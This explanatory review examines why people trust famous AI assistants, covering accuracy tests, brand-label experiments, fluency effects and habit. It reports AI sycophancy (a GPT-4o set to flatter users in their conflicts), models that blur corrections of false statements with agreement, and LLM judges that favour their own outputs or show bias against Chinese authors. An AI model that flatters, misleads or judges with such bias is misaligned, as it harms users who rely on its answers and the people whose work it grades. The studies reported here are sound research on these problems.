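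Indexes that combine many benchmarks into one capability score, and benchmarks of factual accuracy, are the obvious substitutes for tests of assistants, but they usually rank models rather than the assistants people recognize. A company's best model may top a ranking while most free users of its assistant get a weaker one. The EBU tested free versions because it wanted answers like those most people see, and it notes that free versions had improved less than paid ones since its test. We can't turn a ranking of models into an α without knowing which model each person would get, and the awareness surveys don't record that.

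A capability score may also be a poor measure of the criterion. A model that excels at programming and mathematics can still give out-of-date answers about the news. In the EBU study, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in late May 2025, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Such mistakes depend partly on how well an assistant searches the web and uses what it finds.

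### Reputations that outlast the model

People rarely forget a famous assistant's name when the company replaces the model behind it or a competitor releases a better one. An assistant's fame therefore tends to grow over time, even though any new release can change how assistants rank on accuracy.

NewsGuard's tests show how quickly that can happen. In August 2024, Perplexity repeated none of the false claims, Gemini repeated 7% and Claude 10%. A year later, the order had reversed, with Claude still at 10%, Gemini at 17% and Perplexity at 47%. The Decoder singles out Perplexity's decline as the most striking change. Someone who remembered only from the 2024 results that Perplexity was reliable would have had good reason to trust it, but would have been badly wrong within a year.

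The main cause seems to have been a change in how chatbots behave, rather than a loss of knowledge. In 2024, the chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions. By August 2025, the same products, under the same names, could search the web and declined none. A chatbot that used to avoid mistakes by not answering now had more opportunities to repeat falsehoods found online.

Bad reputations can also go out of date. In the BBC's first study, which used answers from December 2024, 46% of Gemini's answers had significant accuracy problems, compared with 31% across all four assistants. In the BBC's part of the EBU study six months later, Gemini's figure was 25%, the same as the average. ChatGPT and Perplexity had not improved. Some of the differences between rounds may come from the versions tested, because the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round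 and free ones in the second.

Even a careful test can be out of date by the time people read it. The EBU tested ChatGPT when its free version ran on GPT-4o. By the time the results came out in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced that model with a version of GPT-5.

People could correct an old impression by trying several assistants, but many don't. Pink reports that about 29% of respondents cited satisfaction with their current AI as a reason for not switching, up 4 points in four months. Others learn a name without trying the product. Over the same period, awareness of Grok rose by 7.5 points, but active use rose by only 1.5.

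YouGov's American data for 2026 may reflect an out-of-date reputation. ChatGPT's net accuracy score (30.3) was higher than Gemini's (25.3), although Gemini had done better in 2025 on four of the five measures in the table of α values. Part of ChatGPT's lead comes from its being better known, but it may also have become more accurate than Gemini by 2026. To tell whether its reputation is out of date, a researcher would have to test both assistants in the same months as the survey and ask respondents when they last compared them.

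## Experiments that change the label and keep the answer the same

Surveys can't show how much of people's trust in ChatGPT comes from its name, because most people who trust it have also used it and may like its answers. An experimenter can isolate the effect of the name by showing two groups the same answer under different names. If the experimenter assigns people at random, large groups will be similar in education, experience with AI and everything else. Both groups also read the same words, so if one trusts the answer more, the name must be the reason.

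This design measures the total effect of a name, and recognition is only part of that effect. "ChatGPT" may remind one person of a useful answer and another of an embarrassing news story. To isolate recognition, a researcher would need names that people have heard of but know nothing else about.

The experiments also go beyond the recognition heuristic, which only covers judgments from memory. Participants can read the answer and judge it on its merits, so the name should matter less. If the name still matters a lot, it could easily lead people to over-trust a bad answer.

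### Known labels on peanut butter

Consumer researchers used this design long before there were AI assistants. In 1990, Wayne Hoyer and Steven Brown published an experiment with two brands of peanut butter. People in a preliminary test had rated one as clearly better. According to Decision Science News' *Recognition can be stronger than perception*, 59% of people picked out the better peanut butter when they tasted three unlabelled samples. Guessing would have given 33%, so people could taste the difference.

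For another group, Hoyer and Brown put a nationally known label on one jar and unknown labels on the other two. When the better peanut butter was in a jar with an unknown label, 20% of people chose it and 73% chose the known brand. In another test, all three jars held the same peanut butter, and 75% chose the known brand.

About three quarters of people chose the known label whether its contents were worse than a competitor's or identical to them, so taste hardly seems to have mattered once a label was familiar. This resembles the strict form of the recognition heuristic, in which no other information can reverse the choice, although here people had new evidence from tasting the products.

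Macdonald and Sharp (2000), in *Brand awareness effects on consumer decision making*, repeated the experiment with a similar product, a larger sample and a mixture of experienced and inexperienced buyers. Their participants also overwhelmingly preferred the known brand, despite differences in quality and price. They decided faster and sampled fewer brands than people who knew none of the brands. Over repeated choices, some moved away from the known brand but tended to return to it in the later rounds.

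Hoyer and Brown originally found that people who knew none of the brands were more likely to choose the better product on their final try than people who knew one of them, but Macdonald and Sharp found little support for this. The evidence that a known name attracts buyers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves them with a worse product.

Choosing peanut butter is also a poor model for judging a medical or legal answer. A bad choice does almost no harm, and "better" peanut butter is only what most tasters prefer. But the sampling result is relevant to AI assistants, because someone who tries only the assistant they have heard of never sees answers from others that might change their mind.

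### The same search results under four names

Jansen, Zhang and Zhang (2007), in *Brand Awareness and the Evaluation of Search Results*, tested the effect of a name on a product much closer to an AI assistant. They sent Google four queries, about camping in Mexico, laser removal, manufactured homes and techno music. They removed everything that identified Google from the results and put the same results on pages that looked like Google, Yahoo!, MSN Live Search or AI2RS. Nobody could have known AI2RS, because the researchers had built it.

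Thirty-two students aged 18 to 25 worked through all four queries, and the researchers varied the order of the queries and search engines. At the end, participants opened every page they had skipped, so they had seen all the pages they rated. The table shows the average share of results they judged relevant.

| Name on the page | Camping | Laser removal | Homes | Music | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
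| Yahoo! | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Google | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| MSN | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| AI2RS | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Yahoo!'s score was 15.3% above the overall average and AI2RS's was 10.3% below it, a gap that Jansen and colleagues report as about 25%. All three known names scored higher on average than the unknown one, AI2RS, as the recognition heuristic would predict. But the gap between Yahoo! and MSN was four times as large as the gap between MSN and AI2RS, and the heuristic can't explain the larger gap because Yahoo! and MSN were both well known.

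The scores for individual queries are also much less consistent than the averages. Under Google's name, the results scored 0.69 for the query about manufactured homes, but between 0.25 and 0.27 for the other three. On all three, Google scored lower than AI2RS, the search engine nobody had heard of. Without the query about homes, Google's average would be 0.26, the lowest of the four, and AI2RS's would be 0.34, only slightly below Yahoo!'s 0.37.

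We would expect swings like these from a very small experiment. Thirty-two people with four queries each make 128 sessions, or about eight for each combination of name and query. The short paper includes no significance test. It is good evidence that the design is workable, but it only weakly supports the claim that a famous name improves ratings, let alone by 25%.

The participants' remarks suggest that at least some of them used recognition. One who was looking for medical information wanted a site from "a doctor or company that I have heard of and trust". Another recognized AOL but never used it because he thought it was inferior.

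### Health advice from a nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

The largest recent experiment of this kind with a famous assistant is about health advice. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional person asked for advice. The answers came from one of three supposed sources:

- a licensed human nurse replying through an online patient portal
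- an "AI nurse", which the researchers described as a custom system trained on medical data
- ChatGPT, which they described as a general-purpose AI that OpenAI had not built for clinical use

Each participant saw only one source but read about three scenarios: whether to eat eggs when trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to an emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze eggs for a later pregnancy. The table gives the average ratings. The first two columns cover only the cholesterol and chest discomfort scenarios.

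| Source on the label | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Patient should take it (1–4) | Competence of the source (1–7) | Benevolence of the source (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 | 5.39 |
| "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 | 4.76 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 | 4.81 |

Participants rated the human nurse higher than either AI on every measure. ChatGPT scored slightly higher than the AI nurse each time, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Given the margins of error, the true gap in credibility is probably between about 0.06 points in the AI nurse's favour and 0.22 in ChatGPT's. Even a gap of 0.22 would be smaller than the one between the human nurse and either AI.

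The experiment can't show how much ChatGPT's fame affected ratings, because the two AI labels differ in both fame and specialization. The unknown product was the one with medical training. If ChatGPT's fame adds f points to a rating and medical specialization adds s points, the comparison measures only f − s, which was about 0.08 for credibility. Perhaps neither made any difference, but the table would look the same if fame had added 0.38 points and specialization 0.30.

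Landrum and colleagues had expected specialization to help the AI nurse. They suggest that ChatGPT may have made up for its lack of specialization through its reputation or the *mere exposure effect*, people's tendency to like things they have come across often. They also offer explanations that don't involve fame. People may assume that ChatGPT is good at medicine anyway, and participants who saw only one of the two AI systems may not have noticed a subtle difference between them.

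Although the averages for the two systems were similar, participants may have reacted differently to the two labels. Those who were more sceptical of doctors and medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18). There was no such relationship for ChatGPT (−0.04).

The content of the advice affected its credibility about as much as whether it came from a human. Participants who read intuitive advice gave it an average credibility of 3.46, while those who read counterintuitive advice, such as a recommendation of full-fat dairy for someone with high cholesterol, gave it 3.12. That gap is more than four times as large as the one between ChatGPT and the AI nurse. The researchers describe even the counterintuitive advice as accurate, so the experiment can't show whether people trust a famous assistant more when it is wrong.

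People can also place a fair amount of trust in an AI they have never heard of. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 1,059 Germans the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed either to a human scientist or to an invented chatbot called ChatAI. Participants rated the scientist 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.11, which is still well above the middle of the scale.

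### Other experiments on AI labels

Very few experiments seem to have asked people to judge the same answer under the names of different real AI assistants. Most researchers have labeled the answer as coming from either a human or AI in general. A few have varied the country the AI is said to come from, which is closer to varying its brand.

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot that argued against their opinion. The topic was either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Half of the participants read that they were talking to DiscoveryAI, a new model from an American company, and the other half to ZhengheAI, a new model from a Chinese company. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o.

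Before the debate, participants who expected the Chinese model had less confidence in its honesty and good intentions, but just as much confidence in its abilities. The debate changed people's opinions substantially, but the label made no detectable difference to how far their opinions moved, how many points they conceded or how often they argued back. Additional tests mostly supported the conclusion that any effect was negligible, rather than too small for the experiment to detect.

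The label affected how people felt about the chatbot but not what it persuaded them of, which is a reason not to measure only trust. A famous name may not work the same way, though. Both names were invented, so recognition couldn't favour either, and neither debate had a correct answer. A famous name is also more likely to change how capable people think an assistant is, which the country label did not do.

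*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* varied the text as well as the label. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), some texts about health came from people and others from a language model, and either kind could carry a human or an AI label. These are the average trust scores from the laboratory part of the study:

| Real source | Human label | AI label |
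|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Language model | 3.92 | 3.78 |

An AI label lowered trust by about the same amount for human texts (0.11 points) and the model's texts (0.14 points). Readers trusted the model's texts more than the human ones, by 0.25 points under a human label and 0.22 under an AI label. The text therefore affected trust about twice as much as the label did.

An earlier experiment shows why researchers need to assign the labels themselves. In *Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?*, participants rated the accuracy of statements by humans and by ChatGPT. Those who did not know who had written a statement trusted it more if they believed the author was human. Those who did know were equally sceptical of humans and ChatGPT. The first group may have guessed that a human had written a statement because they already trusted it.

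A user ranking of AI assistants can't show how much the assistants' names affected it. BGR's *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT, According To Users* describes a study by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, in which seven chatbots did better than ChatGPT. The ranking reflects only the answers if the users couldn't see the names, but both the answers and the names if they could. To measure the names' effect, a researcher would need two groups to rate the same answers, one with the names and one without.

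### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people rely more on a wrong answer because it carries a famous assistant's name. Such an experiment would need to vary independently whether the name is known and whether the answer is right, and to measure reliance as well as trust.

Participants could answer a factual question themselves, read an assistant's answer, and then decide whether to change their own. Jones and colleagues measured reliance in a similar way when they compared accurate and inaccurate advisors. In the new experiment, researchers would randomly assign the name that appeared above the answer. The wrong answers would have to be plausible, since hardly anyone would accept an absurd one under any name.

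The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Name on the answer | Follow it when it is right | Follow it when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Known assistant | 80% | 60% |
| Unknown assistant | 70% | 50% |

Here the known name makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow any answer, good or bad. Whether this helps them depends on how often the assistant is right. Call that share q, and let x be the increase in reliance on right answers and y the increase on wrong ones. If a good decision means following a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, the name changes the share of good decisions by

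qx − (1 − q)y

If an assistant is right 90% of the time, the known name would increase the share of good decisions by 8 percentage points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10). If the assistant is right 40% of the time, the name would reduce that share by 2 points. So a known name could improve people's decisions overall while making them accept more wrong answers. A researcher who reported only the average would miss the increase in accepted wrong answers.

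To avoid the problem in Landrum and colleagues' study, an experiment would need to describe both assistants the same way, for example as general-purpose products. Adding a third group that saw no name would show whether the famous name raises reliance or the unknown name lowers it. Using several famous and several unknown names would also help, because ChatGPT has a reputation that other famous assistants may not share.

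*The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) describes an experiment that varies how famous a brand is when AI models rank web pages about products. The experiment changes only the brand name on a page, replacing it with a better-known brand that is at least twice as popular, a less-known one that is at most half as popular, or an invented one. The effect of each change is the number of positions the page gains or loses in the ranking.

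Using the same range of names with human participants would help test the strict rule's prediction that extra fame makes no difference once a person recognizes a name. The researcher would need to ask each participant which names they recognized, preferably at the end, so that the question didn't draw attention to the names.

The same participants could also choose between two assistants before seeing any answers. The recognition heuristic is about this kind of choice, and the results might differ from those for judging answers. A person could always choose the assistant they know but judge its answers no more generously than another assistant's.

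The experiment would have to be fairly large to detect a small effect of fame. Suppose people follow wrong answers 50% of the time under an unknown name and 55% of the time under a known one. If each person saw one wrong answer, the experiment would need nearly 1,600 people for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 400 for each name. Landrum and colleagues had about 500 people for each source, so an experiment of that size could detect a 10-point difference but would probably miss a 5-point one.

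### Warning labels

Adding a warning to an answer might correct any excess trust that the assistant's name creates. The evidence so far is not very encouraging, but the experiments did not vary how well known the assistant was.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about *sycophancy*, which is an AI's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Participants saw one of four versions of the chat window:

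- no label
- a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI and not a human
- a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong
- the same warning, with an added statement that this can harm people's relationships and well-being

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings slightly reduced participants' trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. These effects were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations), so most people in the two groups would give similar ratings. The warnings did not reliably change how right participants thought they had been, or how willing they were to apologize or make amends.

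The contrast between trust and influence is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The longer warning reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09 standard deviations and their trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11, but only the reduction in trust was statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about. They could rule out a benefit that large for only one of the four combinations of warning and outcome, the longer warning's effect on people's willingness to make amends. For the other three, the data are compatible with no effect and with one just large enough to matter.

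The warnings had little effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning changes people's considered opinion of a chatbot, whereas flattery may work by making them feel understood. Participants who saw the warnings felt just as understood and cared for as those who didn't. People may also accept that flattery works on others while doubting that it works on them.

Greussing and colleagues tested a more ordinary disclaimer on another 508 Germans, who read a conversation between a user and ChatAI. Some also read that the sources of the chatbot's training data were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had decided would be meaningful.

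The disclaimer had no significant effect even when the researchers excluded the 55% of participants who failed a question checking whether they remembered it. Participants' existing views of chatbots were much more closely related to their ratings than the disclaimer was.

The information about sunscreen was correct, so a disclaimer that made people reject it would have done harm. A good warning should make people more careful with wrong answers without making them distrust correct ones. Neither experiment tested this, because the flattering chatbot always took the user's side and ChatAI was always accurate. The missing experiment could test it by adding a warning to half of the answers under each name.

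### AI models as judges

Developers and researchers often use AI models to grade other models' answers, and names can sway these judges too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge 30 short blog posts that the three models had written. Claude chose its own posts as the best 47% of the time without names, 60% with the right names, and 18% when its posts carried Gemini's name. Across the judges, Claude's name tended to raise a post's scores and Gemini's tended to lower them, although far more of the public had heard of Gemini. Because real names mix a model's preference for its own work with the companies' reputations, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, labeled sets of story ideas only as "your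 own selection" or "another language model". Ten judges gave the same sets about 0.4 points more out of 7 under the first label. The source's nationality can matter too. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* describes a study in which four models changed their ratings of identical texts when they saw who had supposedly written them, and were strongly biased against Chinese authors. When they saw no source, more than 90% of their ratings agreed, according to Swissinfo. But names don't always make judges more biased. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rank answers to doctors' questions without showing who had written them. Each model placed its own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and showing the names reduced this bias by about 0.09 positions.

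## Other reasons people trust an assistant they know

Someone who uses ChatGPT every day has read hundreds of its answers, noticed some of its mistakes and formed an opinion about what it does well. The strict form of the recognition heuristic covers only name recognition, so it seems a poor description of how regular users judge an assistant.

Recognition could still determine which assistant a person tries first. After that, good results, persuasive writing or habit could keep their trust high, even if they never think about the name again.

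### First-hand experience

People may trust an assistant because it has worked for them. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it an average trust rating of 3.43 out of 5, and those who used it less gave it 2.85. This fits the idea that experience builds trust, but students who already trusted ChatGPT may also have used it more.

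The students also rated ChatGPT on seven qualities. Bouyzourn and Birch correlated each rating separately with overall trust. They also used a regression to estimate how much trust rises when the rating of one quality goes up by a point and the other six stay the same.

| Quality | Correlation with trust | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Transparency | 0.44 | 0.15 |
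| Ease of use | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Handling of ethical risks | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Predictability | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Reputation | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Human-likeness | 0.14 | −0.01 |

Together, the seven ratings explained 43.9% of the variance in trust among the students. Only expertise and the handling of risks made statistically significant independent contributions. Reputation ranked sixth of the seven in its simple correlation with trust, and it contributed almost nothing in the regression.

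The students who trusted ChatGPT tended to be the ones who thought it was competent. This is unsurprising, because believing that an assistant is competent is close to what trusting it means. The result is also weaker evidence against fame as a cause of trust than it looks. If a good reputation makes students think ChatGPT is an expert, the effect of reputation shows up in the regression as an effect of expertise. And the survey can't test the effect of recognition, because every student had heard of ChatGPT, so recognition can't explain why some trusted it more than others.

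### Mistakes that users never discover

Experience would be a good guide if people found out whenever an assistant was wrong. Suppose an assistant gives the right answer with probability q, and a user discovers a share d of its mistakes. If the user assumes that all the other answers were right, the assistant will seem to be right this often:

1 − d(1 − q)

This is higher than the true accuracy by (1 − d)(1 − q). If an assistant is right 80% of the time and the user discovers one mistake in ten, it will seem right 98% of the time. One that is right 90% of the time will seem right 99% of the time, so the user will hardly notice that it makes half as many mistakes. The better assistant can even look worse if its mistakes are easier to spot. If the user discovers half of them, it will seem right only 95% of the time.

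The value of d depends on the task. Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed a computer science student who trusted ChatGPT to fix faulty code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". Another computer science student began to distrust it for research when he looked up its references and found that they didn't exist. The students in the survey trusted ChatGPT least for finding sources (2.19 out of 5, compared with 3.01 for coding). But they trusted it most for summarizing (3.05), where a user has to read the original to discover a mistake.

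Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask an assistant questions they can't answer themselves. Feedback on financial or career advice may come months later, and a failed job application can have many causes besides a bad cover letter. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer.

Their experiments gave participants no feedback. In the one described earlier, an assistant argued against answers that participants were confident about. In another, 128 students ended by discussing a question they were unsure about with GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since retired. The assistant changed their minds 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 89% if it had been wrong in all four. The students had some sense that the assistant that had been wrong was unreliable, rating how often it was wrong at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with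 3.0 for the one that had been right, but they followed it about as often.

Many users trust an assistant just as much after they discover mistakes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said false or invented answers had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Unchanged trust may be reasonable for someone who already expected mistakes. One participant trusted the assistant completely when errors didn't matter, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct.

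Users could catch more mistakes by checking, and many say they do check. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of participants reported that they always verify factual content, and only 8.5% that they rarely verify anything. Researchers who observed users saw much less checking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates of any assistant tested, at about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking on it. Users were mostly very satisfied, even with assistants whose references were less accurate. The two studies involved different people doing different tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated, but people probably check less than they report.

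Checking a chatbot's answers doesn't always help. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet some still relied too much on the chatbot. Some even asked the same chatbot to confirm the answer it had just given.

A user can also start with a false belief and come away thinking that the assistant agrees. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models often correct a false statement indirectly or mix the correction with agreement. In tests with English, German and Chinese speakers, most forms of correction didn't reliably make people see that the statement was false. Someone who misses the correction may count the conversation as another success for the assistant.

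Quick feedback makes people more careful. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an assistant running on GPT-4o, which the researchers randomly set to give either the right answer or the tempting one. In the first experiment, people who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. They got 31.5% of the problems right when the assistant was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8% for people without an assistant. But the group with an assistant was 11.7 percentage points more confident.

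In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in a control group, but they still accepted more than half. The experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of money.

### Fluent and confident prose

People may also judge an answer by how well it is written, particularly when they can't judge its content. This is unrelated to the fluency heuristic, which concerns how quickly a person recognizes a name.

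The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had asked on a health website. Four physicians assessed the accuracy of the answers, and 44% fell into the low-accuracy group. In one experiment, 96 people without medical expertise rated some of these answers and some of the doctors' original answers, without knowing which ones GPT-3 had written.

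| Source of the answer | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Judged valid | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 4.26 | 95% | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 4.06 | 87% | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 3.85 | 81% | 3.68 |

Ratings of the low-accuracy answers did not differ significantly from ratings of the doctors' answers. Clear writing is a likely reason. Participants found GPT-3's answers, whether good or bad, easier to understand than the doctors' answers, some of which were hurried and full of typos. Length doesn't explain the result, because the three kinds of answer were about equally long.

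An answer was classed as "low accuracy" if most of the physicians answered "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate, so the label doesn't always mean the answer was false. The participants were only imagining themselves as patients, and might have been more careful about their own health. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the 44% doesn't show how often current assistants are wrong. The way people responded to clear but doubtful advice is more likely to still apply.

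An answer's confidence and length can also raise trust. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) cites work by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people trust answers more when they contain phrases such as "I am sure", and trust longer answers more even when they are less accurate. In the paper's own tests, evaluators were worse at recognizing a chatbot's errors when its answers were more fluent and plausible, which means a lower d in the formula above.

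Newer models are persuasive too. Jones and colleagues compared how often two kinds of wrong advice changed the minds of people who had been confident of the right answer. Conversations with GPT-4.5 did so 42% of the time, and one-line hints that only stated an answer did so 17% of the time. The arguments may not explain the whole difference, because a conversation also lets people ask questions, and the researchers called the source of the hints "an experimental AI assistant" but the partner in the conversations only "an advisor".

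In their last experiment, participants discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another person, and the researchers again called both "an advisor". Participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long. When an advisor disagreed with a participant in the first conversation, before the advisor had a track record, agreement was already higher with GPT-5, at 83% compared with 50%. Nobody had mentioned a brand, so a famous name isn't necessary for this much influence. But 94% of participants who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI, and some may have assumed it was ChatGPT.

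Good arguments work better on some people than on others. Across the four experiments, when people were only 50% confident, the AI advisors persuaded them about as often with false advice as with true advice. When people were 90% confident, true advice succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than false advice. People who know a subject well can resist a well-written falsehood, but they are also less likely to need an assistant.

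People don't always trust a chatbot's prose more than other competent writing. In an online experiment in January 2024, 199 Americans saw answers to difficult general-knowledge questions without knowing where the answers came from. The answers were written either by an early version of ChatGPT or in the style of the website excerpts that Google displays above its search results. After the first question, the average trust rating was 5.04 out of 7 for ChatGPT's answers and 4.99 for the excerpts. People were also about equally likely to rely on either. Both kinds of text were clear and confidently written, which may be enough for most readers to trust them.

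Convincing prose can therefore explain why people over-trust AI assistants in general. It can explain extra trust in a famous assistant only if that assistant writes more convincingly than its competitors, or if people never read the competitors' answers.

### Habit and convenience

People may keep using an assistant because it is easy, even if they don't think it is very accurate. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025), in *Personality over Precision*, surveyed 173 Americans who had used both Google and ChatGPT to look for information. Of the participants, 113 used both every day, and the other 60 used Google every day but ChatGPT only weekly or monthly. They rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

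| Statement | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google only |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| Google is trustworthy | 4.17 | 4.00 |
| I would prefer ChatGPT because it is easier to use, despite incorrect or misleading information | 3.54 | 2.38 |
| I would prefer ChatGPT because it is conversational, despite incorrect or misleading information | 3.48 | 2.68 |

Daily ChatGPT users were, on average, somewhat willing to accept errors in exchange for ease of use. But the survey statement combined two ideas, and some people may have agreed because they like ChatGPT, without thinking much about the errors. Daily users also trusted ChatGPT more, so they don't seem to consider it unreliable and use it anyway. The survey doesn't show whether convenience makes them trust it. People may come to believe a tool is accurate because they find it pleasant, or they may use it routinely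 because they already think it is accurate.

Once using an assistant becomes a habit, people may stop considering whether it suits each task. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) described using chatbots often and in many situations, whether or not it was appropriate. One didn't want to spend time researching an exercise or skincare routine and would rather "have ChatGPT do it". The study's participants saw themselves or others as dependent on chatbots, so their accounts show how strong the habit can become, not how common it is.

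Li and Rychkova's *Understanding Trust Formation in GPT Services* reviews earlier surveys of why people adopt ChatGPT. One survey found that habit, enjoyment, low effort and expected usefulness predicted people's intention to use it. Intention to use a product is closer to reliance than to trust. Most evidence about habit also concerns something closer to reliance, since people can act on an answer out of habit without asking whether it is right.

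If people relied on assistants mainly to save effort, they might do so more when they are in a hurry. Shaw and Nave tested this by giving some participants 30 seconds for each problem. These participants consulted the assistant on 49.9% of the problems, slightly less often than participants without a time limit (53.9%), and followed its wrong answers about equally often (72.3% and 74.6%). Typing a question and reading the reply also takes time, so this isn't a strong test. But when Shaw and Nave combined all their experiments, they found that people under time pressure were less likely to reject a wrong answer and work out the right one.

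### Placement and popularity

An assistant that comes with a phone or messaging app has a further advantage because people can use it without choosing it. They then gain experience with it and may form a habit. But being built in doesn't guarantee trust, as Meta AI's poor ratings in the Reuters Institute survey suggest.

A person might trust a popular assistant because they think hundreds of millions of people wouldn't keep using a bad one. This inference is separate from the recognition heuristic because it relies on a belief about what other people do. It can apply even when both assistants are familiar, for instance if someone knows that ChatGPT has more users than Copilot. The reasoning depends on how well those users notice mistakes. If most of them notice one mistake in ten, their continued use is weak evidence of accuracy, however many of them there are.

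Researchers do not seem to have run experiments on how making an assistant the default, or telling people how many users it has, affects their trust in its answers. Both explanations are plausible but largely untested.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations in cases where their predictions differ. A first-time user is someone who has never used an assistant and has heard of only one. The last column covers an assistant with an unfamiliar name whose answers are as well written as a famous assistant's.

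| Explanation | First-time user | Daily user | Two well-known assistants | Unbranded assistant, equally good prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Expects the known assistant to be more accurate | Ranks it above unknown ones, as a first-time user does | No prediction | Expects it to be less accurate than the famous one |
| Experience | No preference yet | Trust depends on the mistakes they have noticed | Prefers the one that has worked better | Little trust until it has proved itself |
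| Prose | No preference until they read an answer | High trust in well-written answers, right or wrong | Prefers the one that writes more convincingly | Trusts it as much as the famous one |
| Habit and convenience | Uses whichever is easiest to open | Keeps using it, even after mistakes | Uses the one they are used to | Uses it less, whatever they think of its accuracy |
| Popularity | Prefers the one they believe most people use | Trust rises with the number of users they think it has | Prefers the one with more users | Less trust, unless they hear that many people use it |

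Researchers have studied daily users the most, but only in surveys. Bouyzourn and Birch found more trust among frequent users, as did Yazan and colleagues, but experience and habit explain this equally well. For first-time users, the closest evidence is Zou's finding that many people who don't use ChatGPT rank it among the assistants they trust most. Recognition or popularity could explain this, and Zou mainly asked about the handling of personal information. Surveys also show large differences in trust between well-known assistants. Recognition can't explain these differences, but the surveys don't show which of the other explanations does.

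The unbranded assistant would be the most useful test, because the recognition and prose explanations predict opposite results for it. Shekar and colleagues and Jones and colleagues found high trust or reliance without any brand, but neither study included a famous name for comparison. Landrum and colleagues found nearly equal ratings for ChatGPT and the unknown "AI nurse", which fits the prose explanation, but the labels differed in specialization as well as fame.

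No study has measured how much of people's trust comes from recognition, but we can work out a rough upper limit for one comparison. YouGov's figures imply that 35% to 41% of American AI users have heard of ChatGPT but not Claude. If these people relied on recognition alone as often as participants in the data Hilbig and colleagues analysed (62% to 76% of the time), recognition would lead 22% to 31% of American AI users to expect better answers from ChatGPT than from Claude.

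The real share is probably well below that. The estimate assumes that people judge assistants as they judge the sizes of foreign cities, but these people use AI, and many have read a large number of ChatGPT's answers.

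## Why a better-known assistant can still be wrong to trust

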